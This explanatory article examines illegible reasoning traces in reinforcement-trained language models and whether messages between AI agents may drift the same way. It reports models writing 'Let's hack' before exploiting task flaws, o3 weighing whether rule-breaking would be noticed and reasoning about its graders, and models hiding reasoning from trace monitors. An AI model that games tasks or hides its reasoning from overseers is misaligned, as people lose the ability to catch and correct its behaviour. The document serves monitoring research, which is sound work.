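# Illegible reasoning in reinforcement-trained models, and what it suggests about how AI agents will write to each other

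## What are illegible reasoning traces, and why might they foretell how agents will write to each other?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes for itself before it answers. A trace is illegible when a human, or another model standing in for one, finds it hard or impossible to follow. Most traces read like rough working that a person can follow. But some models trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, give a clear answer after writing a trace that switches between languages, loses its grammar or fills up with words that don't belong.

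*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a write-up from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, gives an example of an illegible trace. The problem asks how many weeks Carrie must work to buy an 800-dollar phone if she can trade in her old one for 240 dollars and earns 80 dollars a week babysitting. The trace opens in ordinary English and then reaches "she can trade in her SamsungDataURLﰌ띳MethodInfoช้าง_DIPโดนハウ", which mixes programming terms with several scripts. The arithmetic is still correct (800 − 240 = 560, and 560 ÷ 80 = 7). After another run of fragments, the output ends with "The final answer is" and a boxed 7.

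Language models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Agents that work together send one another messages to read and act on. Some researchers see illegible reasoning traces as a warning that these messages will become illegible too if training rewards the agents only for results.

### How a reward for the answer reaches every word

A language model first learns to predict human-written text. Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. Documentation from PyTorch, a machine learning library, compares this to learning chess by copying Magnus Carlsen's games move for move. Because the model imitates each example word by word, its wording stays close to that of the example's writer.

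Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the model no example to copy. It rewards the final result and does not score the text that led there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. To train the model R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a base model and deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. The model made 16 attempts at each question, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer, which a simple rule checked, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. It earned a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the wording inside the tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on a school mathematics competition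 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The step from scores to words runs through a quantity that DeepSeek calls the advantage. For attempt number $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, how far the attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training then makes the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

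An invented example shows how this affects an odd word. A model attempts 17 × 6 four times and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer.

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 42 makes 102 | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| lantern 60, lantern 42, so 102 | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| 60 and 36 makes 96 | 96 | 0 | −1 |
| 70 and 42 makes 112 | 112 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The second attempt's +1 applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. "Lantern" therefore gets the same credit as "42", though it didn't help with the sum, and the model becomes a little more likely to write "lantern" next time.

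One lucky trace isn't enough to make a word a habit, though. Had "lantern" also appeared in the third attempt, the two pushes would roughly have cancelled. Over thousands of questions, a word with no bearing on success should be pushed up about as often as down. The method therefore doesn't favour nonsense as such, but it has no way to penalise nonsense that appears in successful traces.

Researchers in the SPAR project saw something like this when they trained small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while odd tokens multiplied. Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs that had started from different random seeds. The odd tokens did not seem to help, and the reasoning that produced the answer stayed readable between them. On the set of word problems that Carrie's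 question comes from, odd tokens were rare or absent unless the researchers used both a high sampling temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely words more often, and a bonus for unpredictable text. The high temperature also made the final answers worse, so these runs are better evidence that a model can be rewarded despite writing gibberish than of how a large commercial model comes to write it.

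Some versions of the method spread credit less evenly. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each token influences the final answer, either by altering tokens and measuring the effect or by a calculation from the model's gradients that takes less compute. They then shift credit towards the pivotal tokens and away from those with little influence, so "lantern" would get much less. Both variants beat the standard method on mathematics.

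### What holds the wording in place

Developers usually add a reference penalty, a cost for moving away from the word probabilities of an earlier version of the model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the outputs that the model in training now writes, ask how much more likely each one is under this model than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. As a formula,

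$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $o$ for question $q$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)$ is the reference model's probability for the same output. If the two models agree everywhere, the divergence is zero. Training subtracts it from the objective after multiplying it by a coefficient, and the coefficient sets how hard the penalty pulls.

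DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero and estimated the divergence from each sample as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. Suppose training has raised the probability of "lantern" at some point in a sentence from one in a thousand to one in ten. Then $\rho$ is 0.01 and the estimate is about 3.6. Multiplying by the coefficient gives a penalty of about 0.004, which is small next to advantages on the order of 1. But the penalty applies every time the model writes the word, whereas a useless word gets credit only some of the time.

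DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so any oddities the model had picked up by then became part of the reference. The SPAR project rewarded its models for differing from the reference model instead of penalizing them. The models often still reasoned coherently to the right answer, then added long strings of random or repeated characters.

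Language drift is a trained model's gradual departure from ordinary human use of words and grammar. R1-Zero showed some drift. DeepSeek reports that its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek went back to supervised fine-tuning, starting with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.

### Why overseers want to read the text

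People who oversee AI systems have come to rely on traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the case for doing so. It describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of intended misbehaviour, so that someone can block the action or look closer. Some models have stated such intentions plainly, writing "Let's hack" in their traces when they were about to exploit a flaw in their task.

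Nearly all leading models are transformers, and their architecture gives us reason to expect useful information in the trace. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information flows only upwards through the stack. A result worked out in a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Long chains of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand this text, because models learn a strong habit of using natural language from human writing. They warn that models might lose this habit, which the architecture does not guarantee, as outcome-based training is scaled up, since that training no longer relies on text that humans wrote or judged.

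Legible traces have since become more important in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent now typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning text. Drawing on the institute's tests of models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

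Traces can become unreadable for reasons other than odd wording. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's traces. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design in which part of the reasoning never appears as text. Korbak and colleagues had named new architectures as a separate danger. Astra's decline should not be counted as evidence of language drift, because a monitor can also fail when there is no text to read.

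Messages between agents matter to overseers for much the same reason as traces do, and a misreading can do damage even when every word is plain English. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) imagine a policy agent that tells an execution agent to flag "high-risk" cases. If one interprets the term broadly and the other narrowly, the system fails without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

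### The inference from traces to messages

The argument that messages will follow traces has four steps:

1. Training that rewards only outcomes leaves the text that comes before the outcome free to change.
2. Under such training reasoning traces have changed, in some models to the point of illegibility.
3. When training rewards several agents for a joint result, the messages between them are also text that comes before the outcome.
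4. So the messages will change too.

Schoenegger and colleagues make this inference briefly, before proposing a test of whether two agents use a term the same way. They start with older experiments in which groups of agents trained for reward developed private codes, or shared ways of using words or signals that outsiders cannot read. They then point to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose traces used "fudge" to mean sabotage. They conclude that if reasoning inside one model already drifts towards private codes, "multi-agent communication channels face the same pressure."

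That conclusion is weaker than step 4. A pressure can meet a stronger one.

Step 1 is true of the scoring rule but less clearly true of training as a whole. The reference penalty restrains the text a little. Korbak and colleagues also describe an indirect restraint. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers pleasant to read may also make the traces more readable. Even if the text were entirely free to change, something would have to cause the change, and it might not be large or go in the same direction each time.

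The dispute over step 2 is partly about facts. R1-Zero mixed languages and o3 had a private vocabulary, but people discussing *The unintelligibility is ours* on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether newer models still write this way or have largely stopped. The cause is also an open question. In the SPAR runs, the oddities depended heavily on temperature, and if something similar holds for large models, then "outcome reward changes language" oversimplifies what happened.

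Step 3 groups reasoning traces with messages between agents, and the argument depends heavily on whether they belong together. Only the model that writes a trace needs to understand it, but a message has to be useful to another agent. If the receiver can't understand the message, the team is likely to fail and earn less reward, whereas a private trace faces no such check. But this check protects only the receiver's understanding, and the receiver need not be human or even stay the same. In co-trained agents, whose weights are updated together during training, the receiver could learn to understand the sender's odd usage as it develops. Step 3 also applies only where developers train agents on a joint result, and they can instead connect finished models without training them together.

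Some engineers expect agents' messages to be readable. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) presents a design for factories that combines language models with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). It lists as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read the language models' messages without decoding them, unlike the learned numeric signals of earlier systems. One system it describes keeps fine-tuning its language model during the task, to adapt the model's knowledge of language to what the task needs. If the four-step argument is right, this kind of training could slowly make the messages harder for the supervisor to read.

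## What strange language has been seen in models' reasoning?

The argument that agents' messages will become illegible starts from four kinds of strange language that people have seen in reasoning traces. A model may leave out small words such as "the" and "I", switch from one language to another, use an ordinary word in an unusual sense, or repeat a word as filler with no apparent meaning. One trace can show all four, but some are harder to understand than others, and they may have different causes.

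### Clipped phrasing

Much of the evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has read o3's raw reasoning traces through joint work with OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, includes excerpts that o3 wrote before it had any safety training. In one excerpt, the model has to answer questions without using code for the calculations. It considers whether anyone would notice if it used code anyway, and ends with "Better abide by 'don't write code'". The sentence leaves out "I had", but most readers would still understand it easily.

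Other developers' models write this way too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) prints part of a raw trace in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 works on a question about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. The model writes as a physicist might on scrap paper. It restates the set-up, writes "We need ground state energy", and goes on in nearly complete sentences to a difficulty where the ring closes.

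In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen compares reasoning traces to shorthand notes on a phone, which are still mostly intelligible later. He also points out that the traces are not concise, since reasoning models often copy out the whole question from the prompt word for word. Clipped phrasing is weak evidence of language drift, because people use it constantly and anyone who knows the language can fill in the missing words.

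### Switches of language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on text in several languages, especially those two. DeepSeek saw mixing again while training the successor, R1, particularly when the prompts were in several languages, so it rewarded the model for keeping to one language.

On that explanation, R1-Zero mixed two human languages because nothing kept it to one, and it invented nothing new. Someone who reads both languages could follow the result, and anyone else could read a translation. DeepSeek lists poor readability as a separate fault, so language mixing was probably not the only problem, but the excerpt it prints from an intermediate version of R1-Zero is algebra in plain English.

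The most precise figures on language switching come from Apollo's tests of a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that tokens in a non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, or about one token in 180. The share was more than thirty times smaller in two earlier models, at 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

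Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in context as replacements for English ones. In the trace about Carrie's phone, by contrast, the bits of Thai and Korean script had no connection with the sum. A count of non-Latin tokens doesn't distinguish between these two cases, and it misses any switch into French or Spanish, which use the Latin alphabet. Some of the GPT-5.3-Codex switches may also have been a symptom of another problem, since Apollo found them more often where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

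### Ordinary words with shifted senses

The words that made o3's traces notorious are mostly ordinary English, including "watchers", "illusions", "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage" and "disclaim". Researchers identified the most conspicuous, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", by comparing how often each word appears in the traces with how often it appears in general web text, and looking for extreme outliers. They used web text from 2017, before language models had written much of the web. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this method from an earlier paper by Schoen and colleagues.

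According to Schoen's interview, the model first used these words about as often as they appear on the web, then far more often during capabilities training, the stage of reinforcement learning meant to make it better at solving tasks. Per token of reasoning, the words were even more frequent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in Apollo's own tests. This suggests that the tests' odd scenarios about lying and being watched were not what brought the words out. The mix also varied by task, with "illusions" dominating in some and "marinade" unusually common in others.

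A model can start using a word more often without changing its meaning. During training, R1-Zero came to write "wait" much more often, with a sudden jump at one point, but it used the word just as people do when they stop to check their work. Detecting a change of meaning requires checking what a word refers to each time it appears.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how o3's use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed during capabilities training. They ran saved versions of the model from successive points in that training through five test scenarios, and had each use of the four words sorted by whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario. Early versions rarely used the words, while later versions used them more, and more often for something outside the scenario. According to Schoen, a "watcher" might at first be a part of the task that checks the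 answer to a particular problem, but later the "watchers" are whoever will judge the model's behaviour overall.

Part of this is a change of subject. Over the same stretch of training, o3 wrote more and more about how it was being tested. On alignment tests, the share of traces in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes more about its overseers will need more words for them, and more of those words will refer to things outside the scenario. The word "reward" followed the same pattern while keeping its usual meaning, and "watchers" still means people or things that watch. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are stronger examples of strange language, because nothing in ordinary English would lead a reader to take an aggregator for a grader.

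"Redwood" moved further from its usual meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. In the five scenarios, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment, and sometimes while recalling similar tasks that it may have made up.

The published accounts suggest roughly these readings of o3's vocabulary:

| Word | What it seems to mean | How steady the sense is |
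|---|---|---|
| watchers | whoever oversees or grades the model | fairly steady at any one time, though it moved during training |
| scoreboard, aggregator | whatever scores the model | moved in the same direction as "watchers" |
| Redwood | anything to do with testing or AI safety | loose, but within one area |
| craft | get an answer ready, as in "let's craft" | fairly steady, and survives in later models |
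| Myself | perhaps the model as author of the trace, as against "ChatGPT", which answers the user | uncertain; Schoen calls this a guess |
| illusions | sometimes a false appearance, as in "illusions of passing test" | unsteady |
| vantage, marinade | varies with the context | unsteady |
| disclaim, overshadow | often nothing identifiable | unsteady |

"Fudge", which Schoenegger and colleagues cite as o3's word for sabotage, has hardly moved at all. People already speak of fudging the figures.

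Schoen and his colleagues had hoped to write a dictionary that gave each odd word one plain equivalent, but they gave up. He informally estimates that many of the terms make good sense about a third of the time and not much sense otherwise. He also admits to a bias in which cases he can explain. The uses of "illusions" he understands are the ones closest to normal English, as you would expect of an English reader.

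The models still use English words and grammar, and only perhaps a few dozen terms are hard for an outside reader to understand. But an overseer will find familiar words used in new senses harder to notice than Chinese characters, because nothing marks them. A sentence about what "the aggregator" wants, for example, can pass for a sentence about software. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they found "watchers" and the related terms only through extensive manual review, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once.

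### Repeated filler

Filler is text that most people would call gibberish. In some places, Schoen says, o3 writes "disclaim illusions" and nothing else. In others it gets stuck in a loop, repeating a few words it uses often. When a loop ends, it sometimes comments on it. In one trace it writes that it is going insane, and in another that it needs to get "marinade" out of its brain. These remarks show only that the model can produce a fitting comment on the text it has just written.

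More often the filler appears in reasoning that has a discernible point. The interview goes through a long trace from a test in which o3 fills out a survey about the powers that a future copy of itself should receive. The trace begins with "let's inspect vantage of conversation, myself as ChatGPT, with tools". It then lists the model's existing ability to run commands and upgrades that might add internet access or a Python environment. The words "makes illusions" appear in the middle of this otherwise sensible list, unconnected to anything around them, and a reader can delete them without losing any meaning. A little later the trace mentions "aid illusions tasks". It is harder to be sure that this phrase is filler, because the model may be recalling some kind of task that it has met before.

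Schoen at first attributed all of the filler to capabilities training, but he changed his mind after seeing more traces from before o3's safety training. In those traces, "Myself" and "Redwood" are already common, but runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer than in the version OpenAI released. He now thinks the later safety training produced much of the extreme repetition. That stage included supervised fine-tuning on example traces, so it acted directly on the reasoning text.

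If he is right, the strangest passages from o3 are poor evidence of what rewarding results does to language. They would come largely from a later stage, in which OpenAI did train the model on how to reason in text and apparently made the text worse. The vocabulary grew before that stage, so outcome reward would still have to be the cause of that growth.

There is independent evidence that safety training changed o3's traces a good deal. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model has to record readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log. Late in capabilities training, the model discussed how it might be graded or overseen in 54.9% of its traces on this test, while the released model did so in 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

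Still, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from the effects of whatever else OpenAI did in between, and outsiders can read only a handful of the earlier traces. Both stages may also have contributed. Capabilities training made certain words very common, and it's plausible that a later disturbance made the model repeat them in loops.

### Traces since o3

Schoen describes a new habit in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards, which appears in traces published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A blank space and quotation marks replace the last word of a sentence. For example, the model writes that it must keep something in mind but leaves out what. Schoen can't say what the blanks are for. He also mentions long runs of dots, which are a kind of filler. The blanks don't fit any of the four kinds well. They differ from clipped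 phrasing, which leaves out words a reader can supply, because a blank can replace the word that matters most.

Some of o3's vocabulary carried over to later models. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes inferred correctly that someone was evaluating it but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that GPT-5 may not have been mistaken about who ran the test, since it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The phrase "Let's craft" has also lasted through several generations of models. This shared vocabulary makes it doubtful that o3 and GPT-5 count as two separate cases of language drift. GPT-5 may have inherited it, for instance from training text that an earlier model wrote.

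People who read many traces found GPT-5.1's closer to normal prose than o3's, and Schoen agrees that the newer GPT-5 models write more like Claude. However, the later GPT-5.3-Codex used foreign words in its traces. OpenAI has also released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, whose traces don't show the same degraded language. Schoen regrets this, because he would have liked to study that language in a model anyone can examine. In a 2026 article on how far models can control their reasoning text, OpenAI judged today's traces to be "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". This can be true even of a model with strange habits, because a monitor can often detect whether a model plans to cheat without understanding every word.

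Anthropic's Claude models have a reputation for legible traces. The Opus 4.8 excerpt fits that reputation, though it is only the opening of an answer to one physics question. Schoen suspects that Anthropic's training has pushed the traces towards a pleasant style, directly or by accident. He finds a tidy trace more worrying than a messy one because the tidiness may hide what the model is doing. Other readers think that a model which starts reinforcement learning with readable traces may simply keep them. They add that no models from other developers, including Claude, write anything as strange as OpenAI's o3 did.

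The newest warnings about monitoring, which UK AISI published in December 2026, concern traces that are written in ordinary English but can leave out important reasoning. One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at keeping a given topic out of their traces when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

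The trend differs by developer, and within OpenAI it differs by model. It's hard to say more because most raw traces are unpublished. Panfilov and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer let customers read them, and provide a summary or nothing at all. Summaries don't help in judging the language. Schoen recalls a trace that described a challenge as annoying and a summary that described it as exciting. Traces can also be too long to read in full. In one security test by the UK institute, a single attempt produced around 100 million tokens of reasoning. Researchers have scored traces from 14 models for legibility, but most comparisons between developers rely on someone's reading of the available excerpts.

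Users have also complained about the models' publicly readable writing outside their reasoning traces. Schoen says that users of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable find that, over a long task, the model develops its own terms and keeps using them without explaining them.

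## How common is illegible reasoning, and does the model use it?

Excerpts picked for their strangeness can't show how often a model writes that way. Even an accurate count wouldn't settle whether agents will write to each other that way, because that depends on whether the strange text helps the model. If a garbled phrase is shorthand that leads to more right answers, training that rewards results will favour it, and agents that earn a joint reward would have a reason to use it in their messages. They would have no such reason if the model writes the phrase and then ignores it.

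### Fourteen models on the same questions

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder still. Ten of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned to reason by imitating R1's output.

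GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. In R1's work on a chemistry question about bromobenzene, the opening, which restates the question in plain English, scored 1, and a condensed but clear passage scored 3. A passage that scored 5 has a stray word inside a chemical name ("the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2"). One that scored 8 contains text like "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts", with an answer barely visible near the end. Jose judges that text scoring above 5 starts to become hard to monitor.

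Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. Jose treats Qwen3 as a special case, because its developers fine-tuned it on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning. Model size made little difference, so the illegible traces don't seem to be simply a result of weaker models failing to stay coherent over long texts. R1 and R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote anything illegible, and Jose concluded that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility.

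Jose also split traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each chunk graded separately. The beginning was usually very legible, and later chunks were much more likely to be illegible. Harder questions produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted the scores for trace length.

These models always returned to readable text for the final answer, however bad the trace. So they could still write clearly, and the problem was mostly confined to the part that no reader had to use. But in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, one small model trained at a high sampling temperature carried the nonsense into its answer. It added 4 walnut trees to 6 and wrote "cents = 4 + 6 = 10" before giving the correct answer of 10.

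### The same model from another host

R1's weights are public, and companies run the model for paying customers. Jose used it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of these companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reports using R1 a great deal and finding its traces long but fluent. The gibberish in Jose's examples looked to nostalgebraist like the output of a badly configured server.

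To check, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same grader and the same plan of 100 questions and three attempts at each. The only change was the company hosting the model, which was Targon for Jose's run and Novita for the new one.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
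| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of traces were highly illegible, but nostalgebraist got 20.3% when recalculating the share from Jose's files. The reason for the mismatch is unknown. Either figure contrasts sharply with the results for the Novita traces, none of which scored above 5. Only three scored 5, and the grader criticized those for chemical notation, clumsy phrasing and repetition.

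R1 got fewer questions wrong on Novita than on Targon, which suggests that the problem was on Targon's side. Both companies seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't explain the result. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. That gap is probably somewhat inflated, because these questions were chosen for how badly Targon's run went, and a second run would probably go better even on the same host. This selection doesn't affect the difference in wrong answers across all questions.

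DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. As a substitute, *DiFR* (2025) describes running a model's published weights on one's own machines and measuring how far each host's output differs from that reference. A large difference can mean that the host has damaged the model, but it can also come from harmless variation in how the host formats the prompt.

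### How a faulty server produces gibberish

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server's software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Before drawing, the software often discards the least likely tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's servers typically keep only the top tokens whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%.

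If a fault let the discarded 1% back in, a trace of 5,000 tokens would pick up about 50 that don't belong. The model also reads each of them back as context for what it writes next, and odd text makes more odd text likely, so the damage can grow as the trace gets longer.

Anthropic had a fault of roughly this kind in August 2025. A misconfigured update occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. In a separate bug, two parts of the system used different numerical precisions and got different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic's routine tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A correct answer after gibberish is therefore not evidence that the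 gibberish was intended or needed.

A fault like this could account for much of what Jose saw. Illegibility would increase towards the end of a trace. Errors would have less room to build up in DeepSeek-V3 than in R1, because V3 doesn't write a long trace before answering. Traces for hard questions would be less legible because they are longer, and adjusting for length may not fully remove an effect that compounds.

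Server errors don't explain the readable final answers as easily. A server that samples the wrong tokens should garble answers as well as traces, and nostalgebraist had seen bad hosts do that to R1. Perhaps the model recovers when it switches from trace to answer, because training has made clear prose so likely at that point that a few wrong tokens can't disrupt it. It may also help that answers are much shorter, which gives errors less room to build up. Nobody has tested this explanation on Jose's data.

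### What is left of the count

Jose found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that it would have been right to test the ability of each host's version of R1 before relying on it. Jose had seen clean traces from some hosts at the time but dismissed them because those hosts were labelled as running R1 at reduced precision. However, the settings for the published run also specified a reduced-precision version, hosted by Targon.

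The figures for R1 should therefore be set aside, and the comparison between R1 and V3 loses most of its value as evidence, because R1 writes little illegible reasoning on a good host. The re-run didn't cover R1-Zero, QwQ or Qwen3. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but isn't confident. The finding that Claude's traces were legible is more reliable, since a faulty host adds gibberish rather than removing it. DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero and Apollo's reading of o3's traces didn't depend on an outside host.

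*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and limits to using a language model as the judge. In a comment under Jose's post, the paper's author says that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that the scores may partly have reflected Chinese words that made sense in context. Jose had likewise heard that GPT-4o marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

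A grader's instructions can settle some of these cases in advance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a grading prompt that scores each trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A complete proof in German, given in answer to a question in English, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. To check the grader, the team deliberately spoiled good traces, for instance by putting them into code or rewriting them in the style of o3's odd passages. The legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less.

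With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility and Qwen3 235B scored 97.3%. No trace from the five models tested scored below 2 out of 4. The grader took off marks for circular or convoluted reasoning, and for R1's occasional switches into Chinese. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, Qwen3's score fell to 93.6%, a larger change than most of the differences between models.

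Emmons and colleagues at DeepMind graded only traces that ended in a correct answer. This filter removes many of the least legible traces, but it shouldn't remove them all. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 led to wrong answers. The other 18 make up about a tenth of all the Targon traces that led to at least a partly correct answer. If R1 normally wrote gibberish at that rate, Emmons and colleagues would probably have found some. Their result and the re-run both suggest that R1 rarely writes outright gibberish when it is running properly.

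### Does the illegible part help?

Jose tested whether QwQ uses its illegible text. Jose graded each reasoning trace for illegibility, chunk by chunk, and cut it off where a chunk first scored 6 or more. QwQ then received the remaining text as if it were its own reasoning and had to answer without reasoning further. Wrong answers rose by 36%, and Jose concluded that the illegible text is useful to the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) still cites the result as evidence that such text is legible to the model even when it looks like nonsense to people.

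The test doesn't show that much, because it also removes readable reasoning that comes after the gibberish. Suppose a model working out 17 × 6 writes "10 × 6 is 60, lantern lantern, 7 × 6 is 42, so 102". If we cut the trace at the first "lantern" and demand an answer, the model will probably do worse, but only because it has lost the 42. After a commenter on his post raised this objection, Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks keep more of the readable text next to the first gibberish, but the test still removes everything later in the trace. Jose hadn't let QwQ continue reasoning after the cut because it very often wrote at least as much again.

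Editing a trace can also hurt a model because the result looks unfamiliar. In an exploratory experiment, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* found that just asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test by 7%. A drop of that size can look large when counted in errors. For example, if a model went from 60 correct answers in 100 to 53, its errors would rise from 40 to 47, an increase of more than a sixth. So unfamiliarity could explain a good part of Jose's 36%, though probably not all of it.

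In the other test, Jose left the traces unaltered, had QwQ answer each question 100 times, and checked whether attempts with less legible traces were more or less likely to be correct. The average correlation was 0.061, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 attempts per question, chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

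The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The cutting test compares a trace that has its later part with one that has none, while the correlation compares illegible traces with legible ones that had the same chance to finish. A model can therefore do worse when its illegible text is removed, even if its illegible traces are no more accurate than its legible ones. Jose made a similar point in reply to nostalgebraist, whose evidence shows that R1 did better without the gibberish, arguing that illegible reasoning could still be better than stopping early.

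*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another experiment in its comments. QwQ received whole, unedited traces and answered several times from each. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for length. Longer reasoning seems to have helped, and it also tended to be less legible.

Neither of Jose's tests of whether models use illegible reasoning relied on the disputed R1 traces. The cutting test used traces from QwQ, not R1 as the SPAR write-up says. A bad host could have spoiled the QwQ traces too, and if so, the test would show only that a model does worse when it loses the rest of its reasoning.

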